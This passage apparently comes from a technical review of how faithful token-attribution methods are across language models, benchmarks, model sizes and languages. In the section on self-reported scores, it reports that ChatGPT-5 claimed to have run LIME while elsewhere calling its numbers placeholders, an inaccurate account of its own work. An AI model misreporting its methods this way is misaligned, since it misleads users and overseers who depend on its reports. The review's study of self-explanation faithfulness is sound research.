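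On the comma prompt, the gradient highlighted "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while AttnLRP highlighted "not allowed" and "commas". Tan and colleagues offer this as further evidence against the gradient, but their argument relies on which words seem plausible. The model had just broken the rule about commas, so a faithful map might well give that rule little weight.

### Failures with and without a readable cause

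Two annotators searched each AttnLRP heat map for a visible cause of the failure. If they found none, they turned to an attribution graph, which traces relevance from position to position through the layers. On IFEval, EvalPlus and GAIA2, the heat map alone was enough to find a cause in most cases. On MATH, many failures remained unexplained even with the graph.

The published counts are incomplete. One analysis covers 57 failures from IFEval, EvalPlus and MATH, and the heat map explained 34 of them. It describes the 57 as all the usable failures from the three benchmarks, although the shares in the table above imply about 145. The sample sizes in the first round of labelling suggest that the annotators found some cause in 18 of 21 failures from IFEval, 12 of 19 from EvalPlus and 5 of 16 from MATH.

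Mathematics is harder because the mistake can lie in the calculation. In one failure, Qwen3-0.6B had to continue "$(1.0175)^{20} \approx 1.4$" and ranked the digit 0 above the correct 1. No word in the prompt misled it, so an attribution map of the input can at best show that the model used the right numbers.

The graphs helped with some failures of another kind. In one IFEval example, the model had to repeat the request and then suggest two names in double angle brackets. After repeating the request, it should have opened the brackets, but it wrote "First", which had a logit lead of 5.25. The heat map showed strong evidence for both tokens. In the graph, the word "First" from the prompt made several large contributions in the later layers and ended up ahead. This describes how the preference grew, but nobody tested it by intervening in those layers.

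"Readable" is also a matter of judgement. Before discussing their criteria, the two annotators agreed on whether a failure had a visible cause in 71% of cases on IFEval, 50% on MATH and 47% on EvalPlus. When they sorted the explained failures into three patterns, they agreed on only 39% of IFEval cases, little better than the 33% expected from guessing among three equally common labels. Agreement on the two judgements later rose to 88% and 83%, but the team measured this only on EvalPlus.

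The most common pattern on every benchmark was too little weight on relevant tokens. In a set of 20 IFEval failures, this was the only problem in 70%, too much weight on irrelevant tokens was the only problem in 5%, and both occurred in 25%. In an EvalPlus example of excess weight, the program should have looped from the smaller of two numbers to the larger, but the model wrote "(a" instead of "(min". The attribution map gave a high score to an earlier "(a" in the function's first line.

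Saying that a model gave part of its prompt "too little weight" requires a standard for how much is normal, and the obvious standard is how much the same model gives it when it succeeds. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on 2,500 prompts such as "The capital of France is" while forbidding the expected word. The model paid more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of its failures, but also in 93% of its successes, so this pattern alone does not explain the failures. Tan and colleagues do not report the corresponding rate for correct answers.

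Rana also found that the ban raised the forbidden word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. If something similar happened with the comma, the word "commas" made the model more likely to produce one, which is a different error from giving the word too little weight. Tan and colleagues count any failure to give "commas" a negative score as underweighting, so their label covers both errors.

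Studies of attention don't agree on a general cause either. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) reports that when reasoning made models worse at following an instruction, they generally paid less attention to its constraints while answering. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026), which tested mathematics problems with added constraints, reports that models paid more attention to the constraints in failed answers, especially towards the end.

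### Following errors through Olmo-3's training

Tan and colleagues also took IFEval failures from an early version of Olmo-3-7B-Think, after 1,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning, and examined the same pairs of tokens in later versions. The preference for the wrong token declined steadily. The scores changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and again between 8,000 and 10,000, mainly because the task description and the answer so far supported the wrong token less. The instruction's scores fell more gradually. Training on pairs of better and worse answers (DPO) then shifted the scores of all three parts of the text further towards the right token, while the final stage of reinforcement learning changed little.

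Tan and colleagues see this as evidence that training corrects failures through systematic shifts in attribution. Their selection of cases weakens that conclusion, because they chose pairs on which the early model clearly preferred the wrong token. Almost any later version would prefer it less on average, even one that was no better overall. Tracking pairs that the early model got right would show how much of the decline is due to selection. The maps show where in the text the change occurs, which early in training was mostly outside the instruction. They aren't independent evidence of improvement, because they divide up the same logit difference that is shrinking.

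### Agent logs

GAIA2 is the hardest setting for this method because its inputs are by far the longest. Most of the usable failures had a readable heat map, which is encouraging, but each map shows only what affected the wrong token directly. An agent often acts on a summary it wrote of something that a user or tool reported much earlier.

*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) compared a single attribution pass with repeated tracing, which follows each message back to its own sources. In one airline conversation, the agent promises a full refund from travel insurance. A single pass pointed to the message confirming the cancellation, which doesn't mention insurance. Repeated tracing led to the user's stated health reason. Across four models, a single pass found 11–38% of the original sources and repeated tracing found 82–94%. However, language models wrote most of the answer key, and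 for many conversations the attribution came from a different model than the one that wrote the text. The results therefore show where information entered the conversation, which may differ from what the agent relied on.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, reveal the log to the model one component at a time and score each by how much it raises the probability of the final action $a$:

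$$g_i = \log p(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_i) - \log p(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_{i-1})$$

In the team's example, a customer asks about a late parcel and the agent issues a refund because of a stored memory that refunds had earned high ratings. The score depends on the order of events, so if a later tool result had also favoured a refund, the memory would have received most of the credit because it came first. The team built the eight logs it used to test the method.

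A single action can also contain several decisions. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) points out that the choice of a tool and the identifier passed to it may have different sources, so looking for one main cause can mislead. Contrastive attribution handles this fairly naturally, because it can examine each decision separately, comparing two tool names for one and two order numbers for the other.

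### What a repair leaves open

A successful repair shows that the wrong token's lead depended on the masked tokens, at least under that form of masking. It doesn't show that the model was wrong to use them. In the invented example, masking "Shakespearean" cuts the comma's lead from 2.0 to 0.5, and masking "halls" as well puts "and" ahead by 0.1. This repairs the failure without making the model any better at following the ban on commas. The user also can't delete "Shakespearean" from the prompt without losing the style they asked for. Tan and colleagues suggest using the maps to revise prompts, which makes more sense when the influential words are dispensable.

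One failure may also have several repairs. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) edited an agent's plan or instructions at a suspected step and let the system continue from there. This turned 18–28% of failed runs on two agent benchmarks into successes, and different edits could each rescue the same task. They also judged the labelled error uncertain in 14 of 29 cases from GAIA, an earlier benchmark for AI assistants. In nine of the 14, the agents had tried several strategies, each with its own possible mistake, so it may be wrong to look for a single token where such a run failed.

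The masking test can't check the most common diagnosis, which was that the model gave too little weight to tokens that opposed the error. The test removes tokens that supported the error, and removing a neglected instruction wouldn't show that neglect caused the failure. A direct test would strengthen the instruction, for example by repeating the ban on commas at the end of the prompt, and compare the effect with repeating another sentence of similar length. The model should then write the whole answer again, because a ban that stops the comma after "halls" may not stop the next one.

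## Differences between model families and sizes

Most of the tests described so far compare several attribution methods on one model. Comparing models is harder because a removal score depends on both how the model uses its input and how good the attribution map is.

### Why raw scores mislead

In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) found eleven studies at top machine-learning venues that compared models by raw AOPC, the average output change in a removal test. To test whether such comparisons make sense, they tried every possible removal order on short Yelp reviews. The best order gives the highest comprehensiveness any attribution map could reach. This limit was about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and about 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp reviews, so a score of 0.25 is close to the maximum for the first model but poor for the second.

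Two linear models show the cause. Both output 1 when all four input features are present, and the correct attribution map is known for each.

| Contributions of the four features | Comprehensiveness of the correct map | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.50 to 0.75 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.35 to 0.90 |

Removing the first model's features one at a time, most important first, lowers its output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1, which averages 0.75. The second model's average is higher because its output falls by 0.7 at the first step. Both attribution maps are perfect, and the second scores better only because its model relies mainly on one feature.

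Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score to its possible range:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

After rescaling, both correct maps have a comprehensiveness of 1. In experiments with twelve fine-tuned BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 models, rescaling often changed the ranking of the models but rarely changed the ranking of the methods on a given model. On AG News, the rank correlation between raw and rescaled comprehensiveness was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods. Finding the limits for a 512-token input takes about ten minutes, even with an approximate search and a model as small as BERT.

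ICE's normalised score retention corrects for the model's confidence with and without the text. The two hypothetical models below lose the same amount of probability when given only the highest-scored words of a review.

| | Full review | Highest-scored words only | Empty review | Loss | Normalised retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Model B | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

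Model B looks much worse because it was less confident to begin with. If its score for an empty review were 0.30 instead of 0.50, its retention would jump to 0.63 even if it processed the words the same way.

Win rates avoid this problem because all the token sets for one review share the same full and empty scores. These scores can't affect which set wins, as long as the model is more confident with the review than without it. But win rates still depend on how the evidence is distributed across tokens. Suppose a review has 20 tokens and the test keeps four. If the prediction depends on a single token, a perfect map beats the 80% of random sets that miss it. If any one of ten tokens is enough, a perfect map beats only the 4% of random sets that contain none of them.

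Tokenizers also complicate comparisons, since the top 20% of tokens may be whole words for one model and fragments for another. Scoring larger units helps. Walker and Ewetz, for instance, average the token scores within each pair of sentences. The model's accuracy matters too, because some attribution maps explain guesses. With ICE's standard prompt, GPT-2 labelled only 42% of IMDB reviews correctly, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

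### ICE's results by model

Basu and Chakraborty tested seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each cell gives the win rate under deletion for attention, then for gradients.

| Model | Type | SST-2 | IMDB | e-SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5B | Base | 60.6 / 56.0 | 44.0 / 42.6 | 64.0 / 29.5 | 70.8 / 48.7 |
| LFM2, 2.6B | Base | 45.4 / 41.8 | 50.3 / 54.0 | 66.6 / 45.3 | 57.0 / 49.6 |
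| Llama-3.1, 8B | Base | 53.2 / 46.0 | 52.5 / 47.4 | 85.2 / 97.2 | 47.5 / 42.2 |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | Instruction-tuned | 53.2 / 42.4 | 71.3 / 68.6 | 86.4 / 83.7 | 56.0 / 44.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | Instruction-tuned | 68.4 / 55.4 | 94.9 / 91.4 | 77.3 / 53.9 | 62.2 / 55.1 |
| Mistral, 7B | Instruction-tuned | 57.5 / 47.4 | 83.8 / 78.4 | 71.1 / 50.7 | 51.7 / 60.7 |
| DeepSeek, 7B | Chat | 62.2 / 40.5 | 84.6 / 70.2 | 63.7 / 55.2 | 49.4 / 39.1 |

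Which model has the more faithful explanations depends on the combination of attribution method and dataset. Attention maps for IMDB are far more faithful on Qwen (94.9%) than on Llama-3.1 (52.5%). The order reverses for gradient maps on e-SNLI, with 97.2% for Llama-3.1 and 53.9% for Qwen.

Qwen comes closest to a general lead, with the highest average for both attention (76%) and gradients (64%). Without IMDB, however, Llama-3.1 leads on gradients by 62% to 55%. The gap between the two models on IMDB also depends on the operator. With retrieval infill, Llama-3.1's attention win rate on that dataset rises from 52.5% to 75.3%, halving the gap.

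These results don't support a claim about differences between families, because every family except Llama has only one model in the table, and the two Llama models differ by 19 points on IMDB with attention maps.

Basu and Chakraborty also report that instruction-tuned models have more faithful sentiment explanations than base models, and think alignment training is probably why. On IMDB, attention scores 44% to 53% on the three base models and 71% to 95% on the four tuned ones. But they don't compare any base model with its own tuned version, so the difference could come from size, training data or architecture. It could also come from the prompts, since base models are worse at following instructions. On AG News, the base models have the higher average for attention, and a base model has the best result in the whole table. Testing Llama-3.1-8B before and after instruction tuning, with the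 same prompts, would show the effect of tuning much more clearly.

### Six other languages

The same seven models also classified the sentiment of texts originally written in six other languages. The win rates below are for attention.

| Language | Highest, deletion | Lowest, deletion | Highest, infill |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | Llama-3.1, 80.8% | GPT-2, 15.8% | Llama-3.1, 81.8% |
| German | Qwen, 82.7% | Llama-3.1, 39.1% | Qwen, 70.1% |
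| Hindi | GPT-2 and DeepSeek, 65.4% | Llama-3.1, 44.6% | GPT-2, 68.8% |
| Chinese | Qwen, 60.6% | Llama-3.1, 49.1% | LFM2, 58.3% |
| Turkish | Qwen, 79.3% | GPT-2, 29.7% | Qwen, 81.6% |
| Arabic | Mistral, 72.6% | Llama-3.2, 37.1% | DeepSeek, 80.0% |

Llama-3.1 has the highest win rate in French and the lowest in German, Hindi and Chinese. Qwen ranks first in three languages under deletion but sixth of seven in Hindi.

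Some of these figures look unreliable. The ICE paper's main results give GPT-2's attention maps a win rate of 15.8% in French, but a second experiment in the paper, on how many tokens to keep, gives 49.0% for what appears to be the same setting, with 20% of tokens kept. DeepSeek's 80.0% in Arabic is also doubtful, because a figure caption in the paper lists that combination as producing no valid output.

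How finely a tokenizer splits the text does not predict the results. GPT-2's maps did far better in Hindi than in French, even though its tokenizer needs 8.1 times as many tokens per character for Hindi as for English and only 1.8 times as many for French. The two Llama models have the same reported splitting rates, but their results differ by 36 points in French. This seems to conflict with *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (Zhao and Aletras, 2024), which traces differences in faithfulness mainly to how aggressively tokenizers split words. But that study compared multilingual models with monolingual ones such as BERT and RoBERTa, and tokenization could explain much of that gap without explaining why one model's maps work better in Hindi than in French.

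### Which rankings of methods carry over

The ranking of two methods varies less across models than their scores do. In ICE's deletion tests, attention beat gradients in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task, including all seven models on SST-2. Attention also beat gradients for six of the seven models on AG News, so the paper's advice to use gradients for topic classification does not fit its deletion results.

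Other studies also suggest that the top-ranked method, at least, stays the same across model families. Grad-ELLM had the highest π-Soft-NC on both Llama and Mistral in Huang and Chan's main comparison. FlashTrace beat IFR on Qwen and Llama, CAGE improved the deletion scores of all four Llama and Qwen models, and AttriCoT beat Thought Anchors on most benchmarks for four models built on Llama and Qwen. HETA came first on GPT-J, Phi-3, Llama and Qwen, but the paper's tables contain copied figures, so they can't support a claim about model families.

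The developers of the winning method ran all of these comparisons, which may explain some of the consistency. The lower ranks are less stable. In Huang and Chan's tests of π-Soft-NC, raw attention did worse than random tokens on Llama but slightly better on Mistral. A method may therefore still outperform its rivals on a new model even if it no longer outperforms chance.

### Models that agree on the answer for different reasons

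One reason for these differences is that models rely on different parts of the same text. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) calculated leave-one-out scores for eleven Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini models on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. Each score was the change in the log-odds of "yes" against "no" after deleting part of the text. They then squared the correlation between two models' scores, so 1 means one model's scores predict the other's perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

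Median agreement across all pairs of models was 0.72 for predictions but only 0.45 for the effects of deleting sentences, and 0.17 for the effects of deleting single words. Shuffled sentence scores gave an agreement of 0.175. Repeated runs gave at least 0.91, so random variation between runs explains little of the disagreement over sentences. Every model received the same deletions of sentences or whole words, so differences between tokenizers did not affect which text was removed.

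Much of the agreement on predictions is agreement on the answer. When Chlenski and colleagues looked only at questions that both models correctly answered "yes", agreement on predictions fell to 0.21 and agreement on sentence deletions rose to 0.56.

Average attention was nearly the same across open models (median agreement 0.90), but it explained less than 1% of the variation in leave-one-out scores. A method that gives nearly the same attributions for every model can't be equally faithful to models that respond differently to the same deletion. Deleting a sentence also changed the models' final internal vectors by similar amounts (0.84), but agreement was much lower on how closely that change lined up with the choice between "yes" and "no" (0.20).

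### What is known about size

Most faithfulness tests of token attributions use models with at most about 8 billion parameters, largely because the tests need a lot of memory and computation. Basu and Chakraborty have not yet tested ICE on models with 70 billion parameters or more.

The few results for larger models show no clear trend. On Llama-3.1-70B, Grad-ELLM scored barely above raw attention, and three gradient-based methods scored slightly below random. In Ye and colleagues' induction tasks, gradient methods tended to do worse as models grew to 27 billion parameters, though perhaps only because the larger models had stronger default rules. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) includes removal tests on Qwen2.5-32B, but these replace tokens with zero vectors, which probably makes the inputs out-of-distribution. Among encoders, Zhao and Aletras found that the larger a multilingual model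 was, the less faithful its explanations were compared with those of monolingual models.

There is better evidence that a small model's attribution map poorly predicts a large model's. Rai, Kothari and colleagues (2025), in *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent*, fine-tuned Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on sentence pairs from SNLI and on pairs of questions that may be duplicates. The smallest model was only 3 to 6 points less accurate than the largest, but the words that LIME and SHAP ranked highest for each model generally had low overlap. Some of that may be noise, because LIME and approximate versions of SHAP sample altered inputs at random and can give different maps for the same model. The study measured agreement between models, so it doesn't show which model's maps are more faithful.

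Chlenski and colleagues found much closer agreement between two large models, Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B. The two models' agreement on the effects of deleting sentences was 0.83, the highest of any pair, compared with 0.56 for Qwen 2.5-7B and 14B. Qwen 2.5-0.5B agreed poorly with every other model, including the larger Qwens.

### Closed models

Removal methods work on models that are available only through an API, and they work best when the API returns log-probabilities. Chlenski and colleagues could include GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which return them, but had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families, which don't.

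An open model can sometimes be used to identify which parts of a prompt most influence a closed model. On the one-third of BoolQ prompts where one sentence gave the strongest support for the answer, Qwen 2.5-14B identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% for guessing and 63% for picking the sentence by word overlap. On the other prompts, Qwen's rate was 47%. Qwen's confidence in its own answer did not help predict which prompts it would get right.

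gSMILE needs only the generated text. Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, alter the prompt many times and measure how far the meaning of each new output has moved from the original. They then fit a weighted linear model, as LIME does. They applied it to GPT-3.5, Llama-3.1-70B and Claude 2.1, all of which are old models now.

They measured "faithfulness" in an unusual way, by marking the important words in ten prompts by hand, checking how well each model's attribution map matched these marks, and correlating the results with the models' published benchmark accuracy.

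| Model | Published accuracy | Match with marked words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The correlation between accuracy and attribution quality is 0.80, but it is based on only these three models. If the two were unrelated and normally distributed, three models would still give a correlation at least this far from zero about 41% of the time. Llama is slightly less accurate than GPT-3.5 but matches the marked words better, so the relationship does not hold for that pair. A second measure of the match gave a correlation of 0.994, which three models would reach by chance about 7% of the time.

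Agreement with hand-marked words measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, so a larger sample would not solve the main problem. The study's "fidelity" measure is closer to faithfulness because it compares the linear model's predictions with the actual changes in output. The linear model explained about 70% of the variation for all three language models, but this was tested on only one prompt, "What is the meaning of life?"

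### Scores that models state about themselves

Asking a closed model which tokens mattered is much cheaper. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) tested such self-reports on entity resolution, the task of deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. For example, records for a Nikon D850 and a Nikon D750 should not match. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama-3.1-8B each gave an answer and scored how much every word mattered, across ten datasets and three kinds of prompt.

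The researchers compared these scores with scores computed by two methods, LEMON and CERTA. LEMON is a version of LIME for pairs of records. CERTA copies values from other records into one of the two until the model's answer flips, and gives high scores to values that had usually changed when it flipped. The researchers then removed the highest-scored 10% to 90% of words and measured the area under the curve of the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall. A lower area is better. It was 0.13 to 0.31 for the self-reported scores and below 0.1 for the computed ones, and all the differences were statistically significant.

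This is good evidence that the computed scores find more influential words than the self-reported scores do. Without a random ranking for comparison, though, it does not show whether the self-reported scores are better than chance. The computed scores were almost equally good on all three models, but the models are hard to compare because their curves start at different heights. On the Cameras dataset, Llama's F1 was 0.62 before any words were removed, and ChatGPT-5's was 0.97.

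Teofili and colleagues also asked each model how it had arrived at its scores, and collected 20 replies per model. Claude's replies described a rule of thumb and stated that it had not run a formal algorithm. ChatGPT-5's replies usually stated that it had run LIME, but some described its numbers as "illustrative placeholders". The procedure described in Llama's replies changed from one reply to the next.

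Claude's self-reported scores seemed much more faithful for correct answers than for wrong ones. The areas under the F1 curve differed by almost 0.5 for two of the three prompts. This difference is hard to interpret because, if all the original answers in a group are wrong, F1 starts at 0 and the area can grow only when removing words corrects some of them. A large area could then mean that the model had correctly identified the words that caused its mistakes.

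Self-reported scores can still save computation. ELLMER, a method by Teofili and colleagues, collects these scores with three different prompts, keeps the words that come up most often, and runs CERTA or LEMON only on those words. Its area differed from CERTA's by 0.01 on average, and the hybrid versions used 10 to 100 times fewer tokens than the full methods.

Results on other tasks are mixed. The MExGen team found that models' own rankings usually did worse than removal methods, and *Mind the Gap* reports that self-explanations from models of 1 to 70 billion parameters were plausible but not fully faithful. By contrast, *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) reports that words chosen by four language models were about as faithful as those chosen by LRP. The choice of comparison method may explain part of the difference,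 because LEMON and CERTA query the model with altered inputs, much like the removal test, while LRP does not.

### Explanations in words

In the broadest comparison of models, *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) studied explanations written as ordinary sentences. They tested 62 models from eight families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question and checked whether the answer changed and whether the explanation mentioned the new word. Faithful explanations should mention words that change the answer more often than words that don't.

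Siegel and colleagues found that larger models scored higher on faithfulness. They also compared 31 base models with their instruction-tuned versions, a comparison missing from ICE, and found that tuning had no consistent effect. Tuned models scored higher on commonsense questions and base models on e-SNLI, and they attribute much of this difference to the length of the explanations.

No study of token attributions is nearly as broad. Basu and Chakraborty tested faithfulness on seven language models and Edin and colleagues on twelve small ones, while Chlenski and colleagues measured only agreement between their eleven models. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) covers eight models but only seven prompts. The trend with size that Siegel and colleagues found may not apply to token attributions. A larger model may be better at describing what influenced it, but that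 ability does not make a gradient map more faithful, because the model does not write the map.
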